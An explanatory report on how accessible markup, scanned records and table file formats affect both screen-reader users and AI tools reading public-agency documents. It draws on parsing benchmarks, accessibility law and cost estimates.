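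| Reading order | Columns of text spoken one after the other | Sentences that don't run across columns, and the "in thousands" note beside its table |
| Alternative text | A description of a chart or map | Often the only information about the image, if the parser ignores pictures |
| Title and language | The document's name and the right pronunciation | A label for search results and the right language for processing |

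When headings are not marked as headings, software has to guess which text is a heading and at what level. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), which describes a system that feeds Word files to language models, calls inferring the heading hierarchy from font sizes "fragile and error-prone". The system instead gives the model each heading's level and indicates whether a table has a header row.

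Good tags are hard to add to a finished PDF. *Towards More Accessible Scientific PDFs for People with Visual Impairments* (2025) reports that experienced users of Adobe Acrobat Pro fully tagged only four of nine PDFs. The study's own tool, PAVE 2.0, detected the parts of a page reliably in conference papers but less well in other kinds of document, a category that includes government records. Nine files is a small sample, but the difficulty suggests that agencies should get the structure right in the word processor and export it with the PDF.

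Data can be accessible without being machine-readable, or the reverse. A blind resident can move through the parks table of a perfectly tagged budget cell by cell, but nobody can sort the table or add up the budget's departments without extracting the data first, and WCAG doesn't require a download. Software can easily load a CSV with the columns `dept_cd` and `fy27_amt`, but a resident can't tell what department 0412 is. The CSV format also has no place for a title, a language or a mark that the first row is a header.

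Alternative text can leave out information that both screen reader users and chatbots need. For example, "Bar chart of parks spending, 2018 to 2027" omits all ten values. Captions work better because they turn a recorded council meeting into text that a chatbot can search. For tables, an HTML version with marked headers and a CSV with readable column names together serve both audiences, and a city that keeps its budget in Excel can produce both formats from the same workbook.

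### Does accessible markup help AI agents?

Technology companies tell website owners that making pages accessible also helps AI agents use them. Browsers build an *accessibility tree*, a list of a page's headings, links and buttons with their names, for screen readers to use. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can stop both blind users and AI agents. OpenAI gives similar advice about its Atlas agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026). The agent reads ARIA attributes, which developers add to give page elements names and roles.

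Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sixty everyday tasks on a Windows computer. It completed 47 without restrictions, 25 when it could use only the keyboard and 17 when it saw a magnified part of the screen. SitePoint uses these results to argue that inaccessible interfaces make agents fail. But the researchers restricted the agent and did not change the interfaces, so the study can't show what better markup would do. The paper's concern is that blind people cannot easily supervise an agent that works by sight and mouse.

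*Affora* (Gao, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares the same sixty interface components, such as menus and date pickers, built in plain HTML and in eight popular code libraries. A mid-tier model completed 91% of tasks with the plain HTML and 68% to 87% with the libraries. In a separate repair experiment, correcting the underlying markup raised success from 43% to 67%. Showing the available choices and current state without requiring a click raised it to 90%. Accessibility rules cover most of the first repair but only some of the second.

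Adding ARIA attributes and structured data to existing pages did not help agents in Gao's tests. They succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts with the additions and 46 of 60 without them. With either a plain text file of instructions or Gao's redesigned interface, they succeeded in all 60. Gao designed both that interface and the pages in this comparison, and used only small and mid-tier models. On a shopping site that others had built, rewriting components that were already sound made no difference, which suggests that the benefit comes from fixing defects.

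An earlier experiment on advertisements, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), had a similar result. No agent clicked a banner that was only an image, even one with an invitation written across it, but agents acted when the banner had a real HTML button. ARIA labels worked in 0, 4 or 10 out of 10 trials, depending on the model.

Stronger models depend less on the accessibility tree. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested models on 330 office tasks, such as filtering a list or ordering an item, giving each model either the tree or the page's full HTML. GPT-5.1 scored 73.3% with the HTML and 55.8% with the tree, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 27.6% with the HTML and 46.4% with the tree. The HTML was about eight times as long, and the weaker model more often tried to use elements that didn't exist. Markup still matters, since HTML also carries headings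 and table marks. But an agency can't assume that a page is fine for AI tools because its accessibility tree is, or the reverse. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none in the app screens it examined.

Other design changes may matter as much. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes such as keeping controls in the same place raised agents' success rates by up to 46 percentage points, with no observed loss for human users. These changes are based on usability research, so the result is not evidence for WCAG.

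All these agents were operating software. None of the experiments compared how well an agent answers questions from tagged and untagged copies of the same record, which is the comparison a records office would want. The results are fairly good evidence for using real text and correct HTML elements, but weak evidence for adding ARIA labels on top of them. The value of PDF tags has to be judged from the evidence on parsers.

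### Taking documents offline

An agency can also comply by deleting the file. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses and small governments within the federal government, told the Justice Department in June that local officials were removing documents and closing websites ahead of the deadlines. Some called it "digital book burning". The office estimates that repairing old PDFs by hand costs $3 to $40 a page, so repairing a 400-page budget would cost $1,200 to $16,000. Many cities with fewer than 10,000 people may spend $10,000 a year or less on all their information technology.

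The office, which wants the rule withdrawn, gathered these accounts at conferences and a listening session, and it didn't count the removals or name the towns. Public bodies do have an incentive to remove material, though, because the ADA rule governs what they put online and doesn't require them to put anything there. Fear of lawsuits adds to that incentive. The office reports that plaintiffs have sued 142 municipalities over web accessibility since 2011. That is a small share of the country's more than 19,000 municipalities, but a definite standard could make such cases easier to bring.

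Much of the removal seems unnecessary. The exceptions were written for documents such as old minutes and planning reports, which a town can leave up or move to a labelled archive. The office reports that small governments find the exceptions confusing. For new minutes, the simplest fix is usually to post the file exported from the word processor and keep the signed scan on record.

When a public body deletes a document from its website, blind residents, sighted residents and their chatbots can no longer read it online, though people can still request it under state records law. The body may also breach a separate duty to publish, such as a state open-meetings law's requirement to post minutes online.

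### Leaving conversion to the reader

If a resident's own AI tool can read a scan, a small town might ask why it should pay to fix the file. Leaving conversion to the reader has advantages. Hardly anyone opens most old records, so converting only the ones people ask about would save a great deal of work. A chatbot can also explain a table or answer a follow-up question, which a tagged PDF can't. As the tools improved, the whole archive would become easier to use, and the town would have less reason to delete it.

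Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on web pages in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*. Their browser extension asked an AI model on the user's own computer to rewrite a page's styling, for example to improve contrast or text size. Across 100 trials with five models, 24 pages got better and 20 got worse. New faults were, if anything, more common on sites that were already accessible, including gov.uk. The models were small, far weaker than a commercial chatbot, and they were changing how pages looked, not transcribing documents. The remedy was to accept an edit only if it reduced the number of violations, and this check blocked all 126 deliberately harmful edits in a test.

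Blind residents have the greatest need for models that convert scanned records to text, but they can't check a doubtful figure against the image, as sighted residents can. Using a second model to check the first may not help, because it may misread the same smudge.

The burden of conversion also falls on the wrong people. If five hundred people each convert the same budget, they duplicate work and may end up with different figures, and some pay for a subscription to do it. The city could convert the file once and have someone who knows the budget check it.

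American law already puts the duty on the agency. The ADA regulations bar public bodies from charging disabled people extra to cover the cost of accessibility and from requiring a person to bring their own interpreter. Neither rule mentions software, but telling a blind resident to use their own chatbot is close to what the second prohibits. WCAG's phrase "author-supplied data" is a more direct obstacle to relying on such tools, since structure that a reader's tool infers did not come from the author. The 2024 rule allows other methods that give substantially equivalent or greater access. An agency might use that clause if it supplied the tool itself, rather than leaving residents to find their own, and could show that the results were as good.

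The Department of Justice justified its delay partly on the grounds that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", as it wrote in April. Models have improved since then, so this objection may not last. But as long as AI is unreliable, that is also a reason not to leave the work to readers, who have no staff to check the output. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of national disability organisations, replied to the department that the 2024 rule never relied on AI and already excuses public bodies from undue financial burdens.

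The department also acknowledged that the delay would mean some disabled people would have to request accessible copies and wait for them. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities responded that there is often no way to make a request, that requests go unfulfilled, and that someone who needs to know when a polling place closes can't wait for a reply.

A reader's tool is still a sensible fallback for records that the law exempts. For a minute book from 1987, an unchecked transcript is much better than a scan alone, provided the reader knows it is unchecked. Agencies can use AI for new documents too, because the rule sets a standard for the published content and leaves the method open. Towns told the SBA Office of Advocacy that they didn't know whether the department would accept vendors' conversion tools. Under the rule, a town has to judge the resulting file and is responsible for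 a bad one, whichever tool produced it.

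## How well AI tools read scans and PDFs

Public bodies hold years of records as scans and untagged PDFs, and few will ever repair them all. Whether a chatbot can answer from such a file depends on how it turns the page into text. Tools do this in three common ways, sometimes in combination, and their answers rarely indicate which one they used.

### Three ways to read a page

The quickest way for an AI tool to read a PDF is to copy the characters from its text layer. A program collects each run of characters with its coordinates, sorts the runs into lines from top to bottom and left to right, and passes the result to the language model. This takes very little computing, and in a PDF exported from a word processor, the characters are normally the ones the author typed.

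A program that copies a PDF's text layer, which a plain scan lacks, has to guess the layout from the characters' positions. On a two-column page, a simple program joins each line on the left to the line beside it on the right, splicing unrelated sentences together. Strikethrough also disappears, because a PDF usually draws it as a separate line over the words, so a fee that the council has repealed looks current. The text layer may also contain words that a black redaction box covers on the page.

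A specialised parser usually works from the page's appearance. It makes an image of the page, finds the regions (headings, paragraphs, tables, charts), recognises the contents of each, puts them in reading order and writes out text with the tables marked as rows and columns. Some parsers use a single model for all of this and others use several in sequence. If the parser misses a region, the output omits a whole paragraph or sidebar without showing a gap. Many parsers also treat a chart as a picture, and describe or skip it instead of writing out its values.

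A chatbot can also pass the page image to its general-purpose vision model, which transcribes the page or answers from it directly. These models handle stains and odd layouts better than most parsers do, but their mistakes are harder to spot. They tend to write a real word or a believable number where older recognition software might make an obvious error, such as "Parl<s" for "Parks". Tools also often shrink the image first, which affects small print most. For example, *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes et al., 2026) describes a small document-reading model trained on pages 1,024 pixels long. For a US letter page, that is about 93 dots per inch, less than a third of the resolution of an ordinary 300-dot scan.

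PDF tags help only software that reads the file itself, because they are lost when a page is converted to an image. The main parsing benchmarks don't compare tagged and untagged copies of the same page, so for now the case for tagging rests mostly on its value to screen readers. A text layer is more clearly useful, even to tools that work from images, because their transcripts can be checked against it. When Rangapur and colleagues prepared their training data, they automatically compared transcripts of born-digital pages with the text layer. Scans had no reliable text layer, so every one went through an extra round of correction.

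### Scoring errors by the harm they do

Many tests of document parsing measure how similar the output is to the correct text. If one digit on a 3,000-character page is wrong, the output is still more than 99.9% similar, even if that digit is in the total the reader needs.

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores errors by their consequences. It tests 44 configurations of parsers and vision models on 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents. The pages cover text, formatting, tables, charts and forms, and a sixth part tests whether a system can match each piece of text to its place on the page. The forms include 500 pages of government forms from 30 countries, and another 100 blank public forms test whether a system invents values for empty fields.

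An error that can mislead a reader is critical and must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. The paper's example is an amount on a form that changes from $4,200 to $4,700. Other examples are a dropped "not", a date that changes from March 4 to April 3, a value under the wrong column header, and a signature reported on an unsigned line. A missing value whose caption remains lowers the score by at least five points, because the reader can see the gap. Writing the same table in different markup does not lower the score.

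ParseBench-2 gives each page the lower of two scores, one for how much of the content the system recovered and one that starts at 100 and subtracts penalties for errors. On one text page, a Mistral parser invented a table of percentages. An earlier benchmark's metric gave that output 98.6, the same score as a faithful output, while ParseBench-2 gave it 58.7.

The table shows seven of the systems. The overall score also includes formatting and the matching of text to its place on the page.

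| System | Type | Text | Tables | Charts | Forms | Overall | Cost per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Parser | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 | 90.1 | $0.028 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vision model | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 | $0.065 |
| Infinity-Parser2 Pro | Open-weight model | 85.6 | 86.2 | 55.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 | Not measured |
| Databricks AI Parse | Parser | 79.3 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 73.5 | 76.9 | $0.004 |
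| Muse Ember 1.0 | Vision model | 90.2 | 89.0 | 60.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Vision model | 89.2 | 83.4 | 12.1 | 75.4 | 70.1 | $0.002 |
| Azure Document Intelligence (layout) | Parser | 79.8 | 77.6 | 1.5 | 76.3 | 66.1 | $0.010 |

The strongest systems read tables well, and even a model that costs a fifth of a cent per page scores 89 on them. Scores vary most on charts. A chart score near zero usually means that the default settings extract no chart data, and turning on a chart feature can help a lot. The score of one parser made by Reducto rose from 25.2 to 73.6 this way, but its price rose from 1 cent to 6.4 cents a page and its median time from 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes per chart page. A city can avoid this problem by posting the numbers behind its charts.

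Switching tools won't help much with forms, because every ranked system scored between 68 and 82 on them. The best parser averaged 79.8 on the main set of government forms and 95.7 on the blank ones, which suggests that the filled-in answers cause most of the errors. This matters for public records because inspection reports, permit applications and complaints are often filled-in forms. A misread checkbox on a restaurant inspection can reverse its result.

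Marked-up drafts of laws are also a problem for AI tools. Many legislatures underline the words a bill would add and strike through the words it would delete. On pages that test these marks, the top parser scored 94.5 for strikethrough and 92.4 for underlining. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.7 and 36.0, so it preserved strikethrough but often missed underlining. Databricks' parser scored 22.4 and 34.2. Someone who asks a chatbot about a draft ordinance could get an answer that mixes the old rule with the new one. All the vision models got the same prompt, and a prompt that asked about underlining might produce better results.

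Doulcet and colleagues also found that, on the main collections, the top parser averaged 0.63 critical errors per page and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.75. These pages are harder than a typical letter, and errors probably cluster on the worst ones. Still, even at the lower rate, a 20-page record would contain about a dozen errors that could mislead someone.

The ranking deserves some suspicion. It was produced by employees of LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, and versions of LlamaParse took three of the top four places. They also chose the severity levels by their own judgement and refined the scoring against test cases they wrote. They ran each system once, and for 7 of the 18 pairs of parsers ranked next to each other, the difference in scores could be due to which documents they sampled. Several vision models ran at low reasoning settings, so they may do better with more time.

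None of this makes the broader findings unreliable, since LlamaIndex gains nothing from reporting that its own best product falls short on forms or that Claude beats it on plain text. I would trust the pattern across kinds of content but check the vendor ranking on my own files.

### Clean pages, photocopies and phone photographs

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, a test that uses the same pages in good and bad condition to measure how much a poor image matters. AI models generated its 1,475 pages, so the correct text is known. Each page comes in three versions. The clean version is a sharp image of the original. In the digital version, software imitates wear such as yellowed paper, fax noise, repeated photocopying or uneven lighting. For the physical version, people photographed printouts, photocopies or screens with a phone, or took screenshots and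 compressed them as social media sites do.

Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.34 points out of 100 on the digital version and by 11.61 on the physical one. General vision models lost fewer points (1.84 and 9.30) than multi-stage parsers (5.17 and 14.23).

Most agencies use office scanners, so the smaller loss is probably the better guide to their scans, though simulated wear may be milder than the damage records suffer in a damp basement. The larger loss applies more to a resident who photographs a file at the records counter. Human reviewers judged 83 of the 1,475 photographs unreadable.

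The legal and government category has 151 pages and results for 53 models, but not for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were included in the main test. The table shows four of the stronger models. The text score is 100 minus the percentage of characters that would need correcting, and the table score measures how closely a table's structure and contents match the original.

| Model | Text: clean | Text: digital | Text: physical | Tables: clean | Tables: digital | Tables: physical |
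| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeleOCR (specialised parser) | 94.1 | 87.9 | 81.0 | 96.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| OvisOCR2 (specialised parser) | 91.1 | 90.5 | 84.9 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (vision model) | 88.9 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (vision model) | 87.2 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

TeleOCR had the best text score of the four parsers on clean pages and the worst on photographs. An agency that tests parsers on its neatest files could therefore pick the wrong one for its archive.

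The paper's combined score for this category is misleading because it gives formulas the same weight as text and tables, though apparently very few of these pages contain formulas. The combined score of one parser, DotsMOCR, fell from 94.5 on clean pages to 57.8 on photographs, mainly because its formula score fell from 100 to 6. Its text score fell by only about 5 points and its table score by about 11.

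These scores measure similarity and so have the weakness that ParseBench-2 was designed to avoid, which makes the individual mistakes worth examining. On a clean page, GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370, while copying the amount in words correctly. Other models changed the effective year of a contract and the number of a legal paragraph. On an unevenly lit page, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% growth to 112%, though it read the figure correctly on both the clean copy and the photograph. An agency can't assume that a tool that reads a page correctly once will do so again from a slightly different image.

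PureDocBench acknowledges that it has little handwriting and few historical documents. An older test, olmOCR-bench, does include old scans. It has 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 pages, such as whether a table cell has the right neighbour. Rangapur and colleagues report scores between 80.3 and 90.5 for nine systems. The scores also cover mathematics papers, tables and small print, so a system could fail many of the checks on old scans and still score well. The same researchers, who also work for LlamaIndex, list old scans and handwriting among the areas where parsing models still fail. A score of 90 on olmOCR-bench is therefore weak evidence that a system can read a typed minute book from 1950.

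### Questions for an 89,000-page archive

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), by the software company Databricks, tests whether AI agents can answer questions from a large public archive, the US Treasury Bulletin. This statistical publication came out monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The collection has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Issues from before 1996 are scans of paper copies. The researchers removed the text layers, so the agents had to read the pages themselves.

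The 133 questions require an agent to find the right bulletins, extract figures and calculate with them. Even with clear images, this is hard because the tables have nested headings, their units change over the decades, and later issues revise earlier statistics.

In March 2026, leading models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Agents given the archive averaged 34.1%, and none reached 50%. When the researchers gave them files that Databricks' own parser had already converted, accuracy rose by a relative 16.1% on average, to roughly 40%.

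Databricks sells the parser and so has a reason to stress the gain, but the gain is modest. Supplying the whole archive made a much bigger difference than parsing it well, which suggests that a public body should first gather its records in one place that a tool can reach. The comparison may understate what parsing can do, since Databricks' parser came eleventh of the 19 in ParseBench-2, a competitor's test. Still, most of the wrong answers remained after conversion, so much of the difficulty lies in finding and interpreting the figures.

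The agents behind the 34.1% figure ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released stronger models. On tables in PureDocBench's clean legal and government pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.3, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, released five months later, scored 94.9. In ParseBench-2, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 terra scored higher than GPT-5.6 terra on tables (92.2 against 79.6) but lower on charts (46.7 against 76.3).

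### Small error rates in long records

If a tool reads each page perfectly 95% of the time, its chance of reading a 20-page record without error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to read about 99.7% of pages perfectly. At that rate, it would still have only about a 36% chance of reading a 400-page budget without error.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent from page to page, and they aren't. If the bad pages all belonged to a few badly scanned records, most other records would have no errors. But the 95% figure may be too high for difficult material. The top parser in ParseBench-2 averaged 0.63 critical errors per page. If those errors were spread at random, only about 53% of pages would have none. Clustered errors would raise that share, though probably not to 95%.

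How much reading errors matter depends on the question. A resident who wants next year's parks budget needs one page read correctly, plus the note that figures are in thousands if it is on another page. Someone adding up every grant in a 20-page record needs every page read correctly, because one misread digit makes the total wrong.

### Paying once or paying every time

Converting the 89,000 Treasury pages would cost about $5,800 with Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged $0.065 a page in ParseBench-2. It would cost about $2,500 with the top parser and about $180 with Muse Ember or Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.002 a page. The Treasury would pay once, whereas a hundred research groups that each converted the archive with the most expensive option would spend about $580,000 in total.

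The argument for agencies converting their own records is weaker for people with small questions. Someone who needs one 150-page bulletin would pay between 30 cents and $10 to convert it, and might not notice the cost if it were included in a chatbot subscription. Conversion by the agency matters most for questions that span many documents, such as how a type of debt changed over 80 years, because few people will convert an entire archive to answer one question.

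Checking the transcripts costs far more than converting the pages. At two minutes a page, a person would need about 3,000 hours to compare the Treasury archive with its transcripts. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost $89,000, about 15 times as much as the most expensive conversion. Repairing the PDFs by hand for accessibility would cost between $267,000 and $3.6 million, based on the SBA Office of Advocacy's figure of $3 to $40 a page.

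An agency can instead have people check only some of the pages. Rangapur and colleagues built a training set with 82,943 real pages, nearly the size of the Treasury archive. One set of models transcribed the pages, and another model compared each transcript with the page image to find faults such as wrong table headers and misplaced values. A larger model corrected the pages that failed, along with every scan, and people saw only those it couldn't fix. Models that share a weakness will miss each other's mistakes, so an agency would still need to check a random sample by hand.

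Agencies also have reason to keep each scan online next to its transcript, because a 2028 model may produce a much better transcript than one made in 2026. Converting the whole archive costs $180, so an agency could afford to do it again every year.

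## How well AI tools read tables and data files

After an accurate conversion, an AI tool still has to connect each number to its year, department and unit. An agency that publishes data straight from a spreadsheet avoids conversion errors but has to choose a file format. How much the format matters depends on whether the tool reads the table or runs a program on it.

### Reading a table or querying it

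To read a table, an AI tool turns the file into one long string of text and gives it to a language model with the question. The model then has to find the right cell. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traced how open models of modest size do this as the text passes through their stack of layers. The early layers scanned the whole table, the middle layers focused on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers used those cells to produce an answer. In 200 simple lookups, about half of one model's wrong answers and three quarters of another's came when the middle layers had missed the right cell. The commas, tags and brackets in the string help the model find that cell, so the format can affect the answer.

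To query a table, an AI tool gives the model the column names and perhaps the first few rows. The model writes a short program, usually in Python, the tool runs it on the file, and the model reports the result. The model may never process most of the rows. Standard software handles the commas and brackets, so the file format matters less. But the program has to choose columns by name, and a name like `amt` doesn't show whether the figures are in thousands or whether the council has adopted them, so without documentation the model has to guess.

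A file's size often determines which method a chatbot uses. An inspection log with 50,000 rows, at about 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per row, comes to a million tokens, more than many models can take in at once. A department's budget table fits easily, so a chatbot might use either method on it, and the resident who asked seldom finds out which one it used.

### One table in three formats

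Suppose the invented city splits each year's budget by source of money:

```
Budget by department, in thousands of dollars

                              2026                    2027
                       General fund  Grants    General fund  Grants
Parks and recreation*      3,600       350         3,700       500
Libraries                  2,100        80         2,150        60

* Excludes playground construction.
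```

The heading "2026" covers two columns, and the parks figures add up to the familiar 3,950 and 4,200. A simple CSV version looks like this:

```
,2026,,2027,
Department,General fund,Grants,General fund,Grants
Parks and recreation*,3600,350,3700,500
Libraries,2100,80,2150,60
```

Only the position of the commas now links the 350 to 2026. Pandas, a popular Python library for data, uses the first row as column names by default, so it names the first grants column `Unnamed: 2` and treats the real labels as data. A program that adds up the `2026` column gets `General fund36002100`, because the label causes pandas to read the numbers as text. A capable model will notice this and skip the first row, but that leaves two columns called "General fund" and no years. The unit and the footnote are also gone, although the asterisk remains.

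HTML can record that a heading covers two columns:

```
<table>
<caption>Budget by department, in thousands of dollars</caption>
<tr><th rowspan="2">Department</th>
    <th colspan="2">2026</th><th colspan="2">2027</th></tr>
<tr><th>General fund</th><th>Grants</th>
    <th>General fund</th><th>Grants</th></tr>
<tr><th>Parks and recreation*</th>
    <td>3,600</td><td>350</td><td>3,700</td><td>500</td></tr>
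</table>
<p>* Excludes playground construction.</p>
```

This keeps the years and the unit. The footnote is in a separate paragraph, so a tool that extracts only the table misses it. Many tools also convert HTML to Markdown, a simpler format whose standard tables can't merge cells, which again separates the years from their columns. One remedy is to include all the headings in each column name, such as "2026 > Grants".

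JSON ties each amount to its year by nesting:

```
{
  "department": "Parks and recreation",
  "2026": {"general_fund": 3600, "grants": 350},
  "2027": {"general_fund": 3700, "grants": 500}
}
```

The format has no place for a caption or a comment, so the unit and the footnote are lost unless the city adds fields for them.

### Tests of the same content in different formats

The clearest difference in the experiments is between tables given as text and tables given as pictures. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in telecommunications standards, many of which have merged cells and footnotes. The researchers, who work for Huawei, gave each model the right table, had it answer each question sixteen times and scored its most common answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five of the models got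 right.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-27B | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | Not tested |

Qwen2.5-VL answered 42 fewer questions correctly with tables as images rather than HTML, and Gemma answered 136 fewer. Choosing between HTML and Markdown never changed the number of correct answers by more than eight. Current vision models transcribe tables much better than these two, so the gap between images and HTML is probably smaller now.

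Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested CSV alongside HTML and Markdown. They generated 1,089 tables, from plain grids to tables with nested headings and several sections, and asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4,356 questions about them. Averaged over all the tables, the models answered 81.2% correctly with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with CSV. The CSV versions used less than 40% as many tokens as the HTML versions.

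That near tie is a little suspect. The researchers kept a question only if two small models independently gave the expected answer, which probably removed many of the hard questions on which format might have made a difference. They also tested 515 real tables with layered headings, mostly from Wikipedia and statistical reports. On these, HTML scored 29.5% and CSV 26.6% when answers had to match the expected wording, but 51.9% and 51.5% on a looser measure that compares only the numbers.

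*OfficeQA Pro*, the test built on the Treasury Bulletin archive, compares HTML with Markdown that uses the path-style column names described above. Eleven models worked as agents that could search the files and run Python. Seven models did better with HTML, three did better with Markdown, and one tied, but three of HTML's seven wins were by a single question out of 133. Averaged over all eleven models, Markdown scored slightly higher, at 43.5% against 43.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the widest gap, answering 55.6% correctly with Markdown and 46.6% with HTML. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly better with HTML.

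*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how four companies' AI products handle uploaded files, including any processing that happens before the model sees the file. The study presented 1,000 cases as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV and ran each version three times through each product, for a total of 48,000 runs. Two of the four sets of cases had known correct answers. On one of these, made up of records that combine health and demographic details, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV.

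The average combines very different results. The table shows how many points each product gained or lost when a case arrived as CSV or JSON instead of plain text.

| Product (model) | Medical exam questions: CSV | Medical exam questions: JSON | Health records: CSV | Health records: JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | −52.3 | +0.3 | −28.8 | −7.9 |
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5) | −25.2 | +1.5 | −11.6 | +6.9 |
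| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | −1.2 | −0.1 | −3.8 | −5.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Long) | +1.6 | −16.6 | −56.0 | −1.2 |

Some products also gave less consistent answers with CSV files. OpenAI's product gave the same answer in all three runs for more than 95% of the health records in the other formats, but for only 14% of them in CSV. Taking the majority answer from the three runs helped little. Converting the CSV files to Markdown before uploading them raised its accuracy on those records from 69.9% to 98.7%, so the CSV files contained the necessary information, but the product handled them badly.

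Unlike most published data, however, each of these files held a single case, such as an exam question or one person's record, split into cells. A budget or an inspection log has many rows of the same kind, which is what CSV is for. The study is good evidence that an upload can go wrong between the file and the model, but weak evidence that an agency should publish its data as plain text. The models are also old by now. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out Excel's XLSX format because Google's product returned errors when parsing the files.

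### Why the results disagree

Merged cells and nested headings make tables harder for AI tools to read in every format. In tests by Kim and colleagues, accuracy with Markdown fell from 84.5% on tables with one row of headings to 73.5% on tables with nested headings. An extended Markdown they designed to mark merged cells explicitly scored 73.7% on the same nested tables, almost no improvement. An older test, *TableEval* (2025), found a larger benefit from HTML for questions about table structure, such as which cells were merged, but few residents ask such questions.

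Nested headings cause more problems if the conversion drops them, because a model can't recover a heading, such as a year, that is no longer in the file. Tests that use carefully converted tables therefore understate the harm of a careless export.

Larger tables are also harder. The strongest model tested by Ezzakri and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, answered every question about the smallest tables correctly, but only 88% of questions about tables with more than 20 rows or 8 columns. Size may also explain why JSON's results vary. JSON came close to HTML in that study, where a typical table took about 900 tokens. It did worst for almost every model in *TQA-Bench* (2024), which used several tables at once and inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, and had the lowest average in *T2R-bench* (2025), which asked for written reports on industrial tables. JSON usually repeats every column name in every row, which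 adds up in a long file. HTML is also bulky, and *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that Markdown took 8% to 17% fewer tokens than HTML at similar accuracy.

The best format also varies by model, probably because the models' training data differed. In the telecommunications test, Llama models did slightly better with Markdown, while most others did better with HTML. Wang and colleagues found that HTML tags spread a model's attention more thinly in the early layers, but that the internal representations of the two formats converge in later ones. This is consistent with the small gaps in accuracy, usually one or two points.

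Complicated headings and large tables lower accuracy across models, and both models tested on text and image versions did better with text. HTML and Markdown usually give similar results, but which one does better depends on the model, as do JSON's rank and how much CSV lowers accuracy. Claude's results also changed between versions, which is a good reason not to design public files around one company's model.

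Some questions about tables are hard for models whatever the format. In Kim and colleagues' study, models answered about 83% of lookup questions correctly, but only about 53% of questions that required a calculation over several cells. Switching from CSV to HTML changed these figures by less than half a percentage point. A program does these calculations exactly, provided it selects the right cells.

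### Code over 430 city datasets

*OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the second method on government data. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the mapping-software company Esri, built a system that uses the City of Zurich's open data, much of it geographic, to answer questions.

The system first searches descriptions of 430 datasets and selects any that could answer the question. If it finds none, it reports this to the user and stops. Otherwise it passes the datasets to a model with their metadata, including a description of each field. The model writes Python, receives the output or error message, and revises its code, for up to 20 rounds. Users can inspect the code and datasets behind an answer, which they can't do when a model reads the table directly.

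The researchers wrote 199 questions, 30 of which the data could not answer. Nearly a third of the answerable questions required combining two or more datasets. The researchers tested eleven models on finding the right datasets and on analysing them. The system found 94% of the datasets it needed and got 98% of the analyses right.

The 98% covers only the 169 answerable questions, so it amounts to about three wrong answers, and the researchers supplied the right datasets for all of them. If finding the datasets and answering from them were independent steps, the system would get about 92% right from start to finish (0.94 × 0.98), though this is only a rough guide because the 94% counts datasets, not questions. The researchers also worded every question to have a single answer, whereas a resident might ask how much the city spends on parks without saying which year or whether playgrounds count.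 They built the answerable questions from 70 templates, using 55 of the 430 datasets, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct.

The best score in the format comparison in *OfficeQA Pro* was 57.1%. Its questions were harder, and the agents first had to find the figures in the converted pages, whereas Zurich's figures were already in datasets with described fields. The contrast suggests that code works well on organised data but can't make up for a lack of organisation.

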